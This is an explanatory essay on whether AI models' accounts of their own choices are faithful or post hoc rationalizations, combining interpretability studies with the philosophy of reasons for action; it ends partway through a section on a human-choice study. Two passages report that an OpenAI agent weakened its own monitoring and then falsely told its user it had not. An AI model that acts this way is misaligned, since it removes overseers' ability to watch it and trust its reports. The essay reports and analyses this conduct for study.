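# Post hoc rationalization and explanatory reasons in AI systems' accounts of their own choices

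## What happens when an AI system is asked why it made a choice

A self-explanation is an AI system's statement, given after a choice, of why it made that choice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce self-explanations readily and fluently. People use them to decide whether to trust a recommendation, to look for errors and to contest decisions. But a self-explanation can give a good reason for a choice without describing what produced the choice. Psychologists have studied the same gap in people's explanations since at least the 1970s.

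Suppose an employer gives a language model two applications for one interview place and asks which applicant to invite. The model picks applicant A over applicant B and, when asked why, answers that A has more leadership experience. This reason is relevant, and anyone can confirm it from the applications. But A's application also came first in the prompt, the text that the employer supplied, and the model may tend to favour whichever applicant comes first. The order could then have determined the choice entirely, partly or not at all, and the model could have given the same answer about leadership in each case.

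### From the choice to the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A program uses those scores to pick one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces whole paragraphs.

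A stack of layers computes the scores from the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the standard design. At each token's position, the network keeps a long list of numbers, which the layers update in turn. At the first layer, the numbers encode little more than the token itself, but by the last layer they hold the prediction of the next token. The numbers a network computes while processing its input are called activations. In the applicant case, the model makes its choice at the position just before it outputs "A". Whatever raised A's score there, whether leadership experience, order or something else, did so through the activations at that position and earlier ones.

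When the employer then asks why, the model receives the transcript with the question added at the end and continues predicting tokens. No separate procedure investigates what happened. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the standard interface to Claude is stateless, so the developer's program resends the full conversation with each new message. (A newer option, still in beta, lets the service hold the conversation for a short time.) A developer can also write in earlier replies that did not come from Claude.

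Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that producing an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", a second round of next-token prediction that generates text to satisfy the request. If information about how the first answer arose is not accessible during the second round, the explanation cannot reflect it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) adopt this argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* and state without qualification that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs.

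The "if" is the weak point, because in a transformer, the network design these models use, later positions draw on more than the words at earlier positions. At every layer, the network computes two sets of numbers for each position, called keys and values. The keys help determine which later positions draw on this one, and the values are the content those positions receive. Both are computed from the activations at that layer, so they can carry intermediate results that never appeared in the text. Software normally stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If the provider has deleted the cache, the same model can recompute practically the same numbers from the same transcript, because the activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position.

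However, the transcript a model processes when asked about a choice may differ from the one it had when it made the choice. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers differ in whether they keep that reasoning for later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a multi-turn conversation in which the visible text carries over but the reasoning does not, while Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in context by default on its newer models. If the reasoning is missing, the model reprocesses its answer without the text that led to it, so the activations at the point of choice differ from those that produced the choice.

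So a model's choice can influence its later report of that choice, at least when the transcript is intact. Whether it does so when the model explains itself is an empirical question.

Some of the best evidence that information can travel through a model's stored keys and values comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fixed the words of a first exchange with an open 32-billion-parameter model. While the model processed those words, they added to its activations a pattern associated with a concept such as "love" or "programming". They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The words were identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the stored keys and values. With a bare question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3%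 with one. When the prompt included a document on how information flows through a transformer, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. This effect was large but fragile, since in a 70-billion-parameter model from another family, adding the same document cut accuracy from about 75% to 38%.

Researchers dispute what models detect in such experiments. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed a model toward a concept using only the prompt, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual rather than that someone has altered their internal states. Either way, noticing a foreign concept is easier than properly answering the employer's question, which would require a model to identify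 which of many ordinary influences tipped the scores toward A.

A model's report can also draw on only part of what the model represents internally. The Claude study used a tool that estimates, for each word in the vocabulary, which pattern of activations disposes the model to say that word later. When the researchers had a model think of a sport, for example, and then name it, these patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in its internal representation of a typical concept. Replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was replaced. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past. The tense influenced its output throughout, but the label "past" appeared among these patterns only once the model was asked when the events took place. The order of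 two applications could conceivably influence a choice without appearing among these patterns, and the model might not mention it when later asked why.

### Rationalization, confabulation and lying

Post hoc rationalization means constructing a justification after making a choice and then presenting it as the reason for the choice. If the model chose A because of the order of the options and looked for something in A's favour only when asked, its answer about leadership is a rationalization, though it may still be a good argument for inviting A.

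A confabulation is a sincere but ungrounded account of one's own choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes a self-report's accuracy from its grounding, and counts a report as grounded only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. An ungrounded account can therefore be correct by luck. For example, leadership might have decided a model's choice between applicants, but the model might cite it only because people often mention leadership when they discuss applicants.

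In one of Lindsey's experiments on Claude models, a single answer could contain both a grounded report and a confabulation. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. Lindsey then added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at positions before the forced word. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and in the examples Lindsey shows, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's claim that it meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a grounded report should, even though Lindsey had altered that state. But the explanation it gave was confabulated, since the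 actual cause was the injected pattern. Lindsey calls the model's introspective ability "highly unreliable" and warns that introspection can't be distinguished from confabulation through conversation alone.

A model can confabulate without an experimenter's interference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes what researchers found when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table, including an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It didn't mention the lookup table, though nothing suggests that it was hiding it.

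A lie differs from a confabulation in that the liar believes the statement is false and makes it in order to deceive. Whether language models have beliefs and intentions in the full sense is contested, so a test for lying in a model has to assume less: whether the model's processing represented the statement as false, and whether the model produced the statement because of the false impression it would create. A reader can rarely determine either from the transcript alone. A rationalization may be a lie or a confabulation, since the person or system that offers it may or may not register that it is untrue.

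The wording of an AI system's false statement does little to show whether it was a lie, as a recent incident illustrates. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks largely on its own, had weakened the monitoring of its conduct and then "falsely claimed" to its user that it had not. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied about it* (2026) calls the denial a lie in its headline. It may have been one, or it may have been a routine assurance that the job was done properly, which the model produced without drawing on what it had done. OpenAI has said that it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. An agent's statement about its reasons is harder to check than this denial, because a record of its actions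 can show that a statement about what it did is false, but no such record lists the reasons for a choice.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers who evaluate explanations of AI outputs distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to readers, from faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually produced the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure plausibility by having people rate explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people wrote. Neither method measures anything about the model's processing, so "A has more leadership experience" would score well on both, however much the order of the applications had contributed to the choice.

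Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they affect one another. A faithful explanation doesn't need to record the whole computation, which would run to billions of numbers and wouldn't be useful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler criterion that researchers can check automatically: an explanation should mention a factor if, and only if, adding that factor changes the decision. By this standard, the leadership answer could fail by citing experience that didn't change the decision or by leaving out an order that did.

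In practice, self-explanations are sometimes plausible without being faithful to how the model made its choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them "highly plausible" but "questionably faithful", and attribute part of their appeal to training that rewards coherent, helpful and agreeable text. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that for every model tested, other models predicted its choices better when they could read its explanations. With the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. This suggests that self-explanations contain useful information about what a model will choose. They can still fail seriously. In a traffic dilemma described in the same paper, a model's choice went against its own explanation once the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians. The results also don't show how the useful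 information got into the explanations, since a model could describe its own tendencies correctly without drawing on anything that happened during the choice.

A model can draw on reasoning it writes before an answer to produce that answer, as Anthropic says of Claude, whereas an explanation given afterwards comes too late to have influenced the choice it describes. Reasoning written first can still be unfaithful because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a model may already lean toward an answer and write out steps that lead there.

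An employer who asks "why A?" may want a reason to invite A, which the leadership answer gives. Or the employer may want to know what led the model to choose A, perhaps to find out whether B would have got the interview if B's application had come first. The same answer can be given to both questions but be correct for only one. When an AI system explains its own choice, does it report a reason that merely justifies the choice, or one that motivated or explains it? And if the reason only justified the choice at first, can stating it cause the system to act on it later?

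## Reasons that justify, reasons that motivate and reasons that explain

A good reason to invite applicant A need not be what led a model to pick A. Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction for people, but divide it more finely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez revised with Jonathan Way in 2024, distinguishes three kinds of reason:

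- A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent considered it. Philosophers more often call it a normative reason.
- A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent took to favour the action and acted on.
- An explanatory reason is any fact that helps explain why the agent acted, including facts the agent never weighed.

Other reasons can outweigh a justifying reason. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. Likewise, A's leadership experience may count in favour of inviting A even if B is the better candidate overall.

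A single fact is often a reason of all three kinds. Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, gives the case of Ada, who goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The lecture is a reason for her to go, it is her reason for going, and it explains why she goes. The separate labels are needed for cases in which the justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons differ.

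### The sugar tax and Othello

Alvarez's original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, and this justifies it. But suppose the government introduces the tax to enrich members who have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Its motivating reason is then the benefit to those members. If a minister announced the tax by citing child obesity, the claims about obesity could all be true, but the announcement would still mislead anyone who wanted to know why the government had acted.

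In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. He has no justifying reason, because she has been faithful and infidelity would not justify murder anyway. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he takes to favour killing her. His jealousy and his belief that she was unfaithful help explain the killing, but they are not his motivating reasons, because he acts on what he thinks she has done rather than on considerations about his own state of mind.

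The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that such examples reveal different sorts of reason. In a passage that Alvarez quotes, he writes that a "single notion of a reason" serves to answer two different questions. We call a reason motivating when we are asking what moved the agent, and normative when we are asking whether it was a good reason. Alvarez largely agrees, arguing in *How many kinds of reasons?* (2009) that a reason belongs to a kind only because of the role it plays in a particular context, but she distinguishes three roles instead of two.

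Alvarez argues that explanation is a separate role for reasons because a fact can explain what someone did without having motivated them, even though any fact that did motivate them can also help explain it. Fred's generosity explains why he gives money to charity, but he does not regard his own generosity as what makes giving right. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but her forgetting did not motivate her to stay away. The order of the two applications may likewise explain why a model picked A, but it does not count in A's favour, and the model need not have treated it as if it did.

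Philosophers also dispute what motivating reasons are. In the late twentieth century most took them to be mental states, such as Othello's believing that Desdemona was unfaithful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this as a minority view. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, argues against it with an example. You give your cousin money because he says he needs it for rent, and then learn that he wanted a television. You have discovered that you acted on something false. You did believe him, so the false thing you acted on was the content of your belief, that he needed the money. But that need never existed, so it seems odd to call it your reason. Some philosophers accept that a reason can be a falsehood, while Alvarez holds that you acted on a merely apparent reason. On either view, the fact that you believed him can explain why you gave him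 the money.

People normally explain their choices by describing the world, not their own minds. A model does the same when it explains choosing A by answering "A has led teams", without mentioning its own processing. This answer is false as an account of the choice only if the model did not act on A's experience leading teams.

### Davidson's challenge

In a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson asked what it takes to act on a reason. Many philosophers at the time thought that a person's reason explains an action by showing why it made sense to them, and that causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson objected that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. The missing element is that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason".

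He gives the example of a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. All of this could be true of a man who exercises only because he enjoys the company at the gym. A theory of reasons therefore has to explain what we add when we say that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would help. A case of Alvarez's shows how easily people's accounts of their actions can obscure this difference. Albert claims that he went to the library to borrow a book, but he went because Helen, on whom he has a crush, was there. Even if he did need the book, his claim would be false, whether he was hiding his motive from others or from himself.

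Davidson holds that the reason on which someone acts is a cause of the action. He analyses such a reason as a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as wanting, valuing or feeling obliged to perform them, paired with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The pair might make many actions reasonable, but it is the agent's actual reason only for an action that it caused. Davidson calls any explanation of this type a rationalization, which in his usage does not suggest that the agent made the reason up afterwards.

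His theory does not require a law that connects reasons with actions. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, the laws that underlie an action may be stated only in neurological or physical terms. If this is right, A's leadership experience could have caused a model's choice even if the only exact laws governing the network concern its activations.

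The theory also allows for honest mistakes. Davidson thinks people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence, but can be wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and only one is pleasant to admit. Someone who poisons Charles might want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

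In a 1973 essay in the same collection, Davidson uses an example to show why causation is not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands slacken. They caused the movement and would make it reasonable, but he did not loosen his hold intentionally, and so did not do it for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

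Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, outlines two responses. The modest one leaves it to empirical science to find out which causal routes count, much as a philosopher might hold that seeing an object requires the object to cause the experience but leave the details to the study of vision. The more ambitious one holds that in a basic action, such as moving one's hand, the reason must keep guiding the movement. The climber's want and belief set off the slackening but do not guide it.

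A comparable problem could arise with the two applicants. Suppose the account of A's leadership experience takes up an extra paragraph, and the model tends to favour longer applications. Deleting the paragraph might then reverse the choice, but replacing it with an equally long paragraph about a hobby would not. The experience helped cause the choice, but it would be misleading for the model to say it chose A for that experience.

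### The reply from purposes

Some philosophers reject Davidson's causal answer. According to Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, they need another way to connect an agent's reasons to what she actually does, and not only to what she ought to do. One of the most developed proposals appeals to goals. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Scott Sehon, gives his criteria for judging whether an agent acted for a goal. The behaviour must have been an appropriate way to reach the goal, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs. The goal must have been of value to the agent. These facts must also support claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If reaching the goal had required different behaviour, then, other things equal, the agent would have behaved differently.

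The sugar tax shows the strength of this reply. Child health and private profit both make sense of the tax, so a theory that considered only whether a reason made sense of the action could not choose between them. If another measure would have reduced obesity more and done nothing for the low-sugar drinks company, the government would have adopted it if it was aiming at health, but not if it was aiming at profit. On this account, the way the government's conduct would have adjusted distinguishes the reason it acted on from one it merely had. The account does not require finding a mental state that caused the action in the right way. It also handles the climber. If getting rid of the weight had required him to tighten his grip, his nerves would still have loosened it, so the slackening was not directed at that goal.

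Causalists can reply that something must make these claims about alternative behaviour true, and that the obvious candidate is that the goal, or the agent's wanting it, was causing the behaviour. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, considers the dispute a stalemate because causalists lack a causal account of deviance and their opponents have difficulty with counterfactual situations. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, proposes that an agent acts for a reason when, for that reason, the agent settles the question of whether to act, thereby forms an intention, and carries it out. This account keeps the "because" that Davidson demanded without making the explanation causal, but Hieronymi acknowledges that it leaves the activity of settling a question unanalysed.

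Assessing a self-explanation does not require resolving this dispute. Both sides accept that agents can have reasons they do not act on. On both Davidson's theory and Sehon's, what the agent would have done in other circumstances is evidence of which reason the agent acted on, though this evidence is harder to interpret when several reasons were each sufficient.

### One answer to two questions

Suppose the employer asks "Why should I invite A?" and the model answers "A has led teams". This answer is correct if A has led teams and the job calls for that experience. If the employer asks "Why did you pick A?" instead, the same answer also implies that the model picked A because A has led teams. That implication is false if the order of the applications settled the choice, even though A's application confirms that A has led teams.

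The table lists the main combinations. It rests on the disputable assumption that a model can treat a consideration as favouring an option and act on it.

| Consideration and its part in the choice | Justifies inviting A? | Motivated the choice? | Explains the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has led teams, and the model picked A for that reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A has led teams, but this played no part | Yes | No | No |
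| A has led teams, which made the application longer, and the model favoured length | Yes | No | Yes |
| A attended the employer's old school, and the model treated this as a merit | No | Yes | Yes |
| A's application came first, which tipped the choice | No | No | Yes |
| The model misread the application and picked A for leading teams that A never led | No | Yes, as an apparent reason | No, but the misreading does |

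A post hoc rationalization can be good advice, so an answer's value as advice does not show that it accurately explains the model's choice. An accurate explanation is not necessarily good advice either, because a model that misreads the application might correctly report what it acted on while giving the employer no reason to invite A.

In the most favourable case, a good reason is also the operative one. Even then, stating the reason can leave something out, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Someone runs into a burning house to help a child escape, but only in the hope of praise and reward. He acts on a good reason, that he can help the child, but he does not respond to what makes it good, which is the value of the child's life. Similarly, a model might pick A for leadership experience only because it predicts that the employer will approve. "A has led teams"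 would then be a true answer to both of the employer's questions, but it would leave out why the model gave that fact any weight.

Several facts can explain one choice, so evidence that the order mattered does not by itself refute the answer about leadership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2016 entry discusses experiments in which people choosing among identical items tended to take the one on the right, then cited some supposed superior feature of it. On one interpretation, the position explains why the item seemed better, but people still chose it because it seemed better. Similarly, listing A first might lead a model to give A's experience more weight than it otherwise would. The model's answer would then state its motivating reason correctly, but an employer who wanted to know whether B had been at a disadvantage would still need to know about the order.

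## Whether an AI system can have reasons of its own

An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why something happened, so a model's choice of applicant A has one, just as a bridge's collapse does. A motivating reason requires an agent that takes a consideration to favour an action and acts on that consideration. If AI systems are not agents of this kind, "A has led teams" cannot be a model's motivating reason, even when A's experience leading teams caused the model to choose A.

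*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why a robot behaves as it does from any considerations it acts upon. Its programming supplies the structuring causes of its behaviour, and its surroundings supply the triggering causes. Both help explain what the robot does, but neither settles whether it took anything to count in favour of doing it. Sandis thinks the question matters because, if machines are to make important decisions for us, they should make them for reasons.

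The answer may differ between kinds of system. An image classifier that sorts photographs into wolves and huskies does one narrow task and cannot discuss it. If the employer tells a language-model agent to fill the interview place, the agent could read the applications, write to referees, book an interview with A and answer questions about why it chose A.

### Treating a network as if it had beliefs

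The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics, rely on what the thing is designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last approach the intentional stance, and his favourite example was a chess computer. If we assume it wants to win and knows the rules, we can rank the legal moves and expect it to play one of the best, without knowing anything about its circuits.

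Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies the intentional stance to neural networks. He claims that something in a network can play the role that beliefs play when we interpret a person. He does not think networks literally have beliefs and desires, but he considers the words more than metaphor. In a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the inputs act as beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations learned in training act as standing beliefs about crime. In a simplified version of Zerilli's example, the network rates anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 as high risk, and everyone else as low risk. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the network's rating of an 18-year-old, and a prisoner who thinks the rule unfair can contest it.

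An experiment with wolves and huskies fits the same pattern. A classifier was telling the animals apart by whether there was snow in the picture, because the wolf photographs used in training generally had snow in the background. Researchers discovered this with LIME, a method that approximates a complex model around one input with a simpler model that people can understand. Zerilli restates the finding as a piece of reasoning that begins "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". Since snow is not a feature of wolves, that belief is enough reason to reject the classification as unjustified.

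But Zerilli wants to help people judge whether a decision was justified, and for that he asks only that an explanation be brief and predict the system's behaviour. He allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs may do equally well, and "the classifier relies on snow" seems to be one. He even sees value in some explanations that cite a factor the system never received. If a model uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race, an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still useful if it predicted the model's scores. An explanation can therefore meet Zerilli's standard without identifying anything the system acted on.

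In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that an explanation should give the system's motivating reasons, which are the considerations it relied on, including any false ones. They explicitly rule out confabulations. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert wants to keep an applicant, April, in the running, but a hiring system leaves her out of its top three. To resolve the disagreement sensibly, Herbert needs to know whether the system has different information about April or gives the same information different weight. If it rejected her for having less work experience than the others, he can check her record. A list of good reasons for rejecting her would not help him find a mistake in the system.

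To apply this idea to machines, they propose a "functional picture of motivating reasons", in which something can count in favour of an action from an agent's perspective without the agent being aware of it. A system's motivating reasons are the information that plays "a certain role in determining the output". It is difficult to say which role. If any influence on the output is enough, the order of the two applications was a motivating reason whenever it affected the choice between A and B, and the distinction between motivating and merely explanatory reasons disappears for machines.

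A narrower definition could count a piece of information as a reason only if its influence depends on its relevance. A's experience of leading teams would qualify if it stopped helping A when the job involved no management. If the order of the applications helped A whatever the job was, it would not qualify. The classifier's use of snow would not qualify either, because nobody can tell the classifier that snow is irrelevant. A language-model agent might meet the definition, since the employer can tell it what the job requires.

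Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that people cannot access or understand. They reply that explanations of human action are also approximations. One could build a simpler system that makes much the same recommendations as the original and take the reasons from the simpler system. But two systems can make the same recommendations using different information, and then the explanation would give the simpler system's reasons, not the original's. *Justifiability and AI* also holds that effective explanations should provide motivating reasons, but it opposes such after-the-fact approximations, which its authors have called "fool's gold". One reason is that users cannot tell from them what is happening inside the original model.

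### Graff's argument

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum et al. are mistaken. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither allows us to treat the output of explainable AI methods such as LIME as a model's reasons.

Causal and dispositional theories, such as Davidson's, identify an agent's reasons by the states that produce the action or dispose the agent to perform it. According to Graff, motivating reasons also involve normative attitudes, such as taking something to count in favour of an action, and it is unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could amount to such attitudes.

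The objection is persuasive for the wolf classifier. An internal state responds to snow and raises the score for "wolf". A person who takes snow as a sign of wolves can recognise when it is a poor sign, for example on learning that the picture shows a sled race, but the classifier has no comparable way to discount snow. Engineers could retrain it on better photographs, but that would replace one disposition with another without giving the classifier grounds for the change.

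Still, saying "it is unclear how" something could happen raises a challenge but does not prove it impossible. Human brains also consist of parts that cause other parts to change, yet people take things to count in favour of actions. Graff's premise therefore has to rest on how a network is organised, not merely on the fact that it is a causal mechanism. That organisation differs greatly between a small classifier and a language-model agent.

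According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows what seemed good about a decision from the decision-maker's perspective. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona makes the act intelligible, though not right, because we recognise what he cared about and believed. Graff infers that anyone who gives a reason explanation must be able to answer further normative questions about the decision-maker accurately. For a classifier that counts snow towards "wolf", one such question is why snow should count. A reason explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that black-box models, and the methods designed to explain them, do not meet these conditions.

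The classifier fails on both counts. LIME can show that snow mattered, but not why it should. The history of the training photographs explains how the association arose but does not show it in a positive light. As for concerns, Zerilli concedes that the goals of such networks are "somewhat trivial", since a system that reproduces the responses it learned in training has a goal close to doing whatever it does. Any output would satisfy that goal, so it cannot make one output more sensible than another. Zerilli replies that we still need to know a system's function to predict its behaviour. That may be true, but the function is the use people make of the system, and it makes sense of the output from their perspective.

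Baum and colleagues could accept all this and keep their looser use of "reason". Graff's objection would then be practical. He warns that talk of reasons risks creating false expectations and over-reliance. If Herbert hears that the system's reason for rejecting April was her lack of work experience, he may assume that the system considered whether her years of volunteering should count. A causal explanation, such as "a low number in the experience field reduced her ranking", would not give him that impression.

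### From the classifier to the agent

A language-model agent is also a black box, but it does not fail Graff's conditions so plainly, because it can answer normative questions. If asked why leadership matters, it can say that the job involves managing a team, and if asked why leadership should outweigh B's longer service, it can continue the argument. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the agent might just be producing the sort of thing people say about applicants. Its answers would then be just as sensible, but the employer would learn nothing from them about why the agent made its choice.

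The agent's conduct also provides some evidence of recognisable concerns. If a referee does not reply, the agent can write to another, and if the interview slot is taken, it can find a new time. Sehon's criteria for acting towards a goal require this kind of adjustment. The employer gave the agent the goal of filling the place, but human employees also pursue goals that others set for them, and they have reasons for the steps they take. It would be a more serious problem if a trivial rewording of the instructions caused the agent to pursue something quite different, because it would then be hard to identify any concern that made sense of its choices.

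The move from classifiers to agents also weakens part of Zerilli's case. He says that machine-learning systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so we can safely assume good faith. That assumption is reasonable for a network that rates prisoners, but it is not safe for language-model agents. According to OpenAI, one such agent weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied having done so. Whether or not that denial was a lie, an agent's account of its beliefs and aims needs to be checked against its behaviour.

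In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff extends his earlier conclusion to AI systems in general. He argues that no existing or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because AI systems do not share our "form of life". The phrase is Ludwig Wittgenstein's and refers roughly to the practices and reactions that people have in common. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* summarises the idea: people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and AI systems are not fully part of that community.

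This argument would apply to the agent however well it answered questions. But it concerns moral reasons, and preferring an applicant with relevant experience does not obviously require belonging to a moral community. Chess players have reasons for their moves that have nothing to do with morality. The words "not fully" also suggest a matter of degree. Language models learn from what people write, and people correct them, although nobody can hold a model responsible as they would a colleague.

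The dissertation also denies that either family of theories lets us attribute motivating reasons to AI systems. Whether we can attribute them to the agent depends largely on whether language models can have beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Beliefs and desires in language models

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that we need to know exactly what a system said before we can ask for its reason for saying it, and that the reason must itself be about something. A model can have "A has led teams" as a reason only if some state of the model represents that A has led teams.

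In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world because their internal states satisfy five conditions drawn from leading philosophical theories of representation. The states must carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour and support familiar patterns of reasoning. Their structure must mirror that of what they represent, and they must have emerged from a selective process similar to evolution, which Goldstein and Levinstein take training to be.

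One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Training on the lists of moves had apparently led the model to keep track of the board.

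A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026) make this point about grammar in *The Philosophy of Language Models* and describe a way to get stronger evidence. When researchers erased information about whether nouns were singular or plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been relying on that information. Similarly, the agent choosing between applicants might represent A's experience accurately even though the order of the applications determined its choice.

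According to Goldstein and Levinstein, nearly every theory of beliefs and desires refers to dispositions to act as well as representation. They say the crucial question is whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They think the behaviour of models in games suggests planning but is not decisive evidence of it. They note that Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Even if that argument succeeds, it does not show which beliefs and desires led to a particular choice.

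Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that language models only predict the next token and so cannot have reasons. The objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does, and further training optimises models for other functions. Rejecting the argument does not show that models have reasons, however. Critics can still point to tasks on which a model succeeds until someone changes the wording, which suggests that it may have relied on superficial patterns.

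Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about the mind, which affect what counts as evidence. If having a goal means behaving in ways that the goal best explains, then the agent's conduct over a long hiring task is direct evidence about its goals. If having a goal requires an internal state with a particular role, the same conduct is only indirect evidence, and researchers need to look inside the network. At present, the evidence that language models represent facts is stronger than the evidence that they have stable desires. An agent may well represent A's experience, but whether it treats that experience as counting in favour of anything is less certain.

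### What "rationalization" would mean

People who rationalize, as Albert did about his trip to the library, often substitute a more respectable motive for the real one. If Graff is right about all AI systems, an AI agent has no motives, so its self-explanation cannot misreport them. It can still misreport the causes of its choice, for instance by crediting A's experience when the order of the applications was decisive. Even when A's experience did produce the choice, "I chose A because A has led teams" would mislead more subtly, because it suggests that the agent took this experience to favour A.

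On the functional picture, a stated reason is a rationalization if the information it cites did not play the required role in the choice. An agent might choose A because of the order and then cite leadership. If any influence is enough, the agent has substituted one motivating reason for another. If the role requires sensitivity to relevance, the order was only a cause, and the agent has cited a motivating reason when it had none. Zerilli's test is more permissive, because an explanation invented after the choice would pass if it accurately predicted what the agent would do in other cases, even if it did not describe how the agent made this choice.

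If language-model agents have beliefs and desires in the full sense, they can misreport their motives much as people do. They can also leave a motive out. For example, a model might say it picked applicant A for leadership experience without adding that it did so only to win the employer's approval. To uncover that motive, the employer would have to learn whom the agent picks when the best applicant is not the one the employer is likely to prefer.

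## How people explain choices whose causes they have missed

To learn an agent's motive, one may have to see what it chooses when circumstances change. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades by varying something that ought not to affect a choice, checking whether it does, and asking people to explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the experiments that psychologists and philosophers still argue about most.

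### The stockings study

Interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was of the best quality, and then why. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence such choices by changing how the garments smelled, and found by accident that position mattered. According to a fuller report they published in 1978, 12% chose the left-most pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the right-most.

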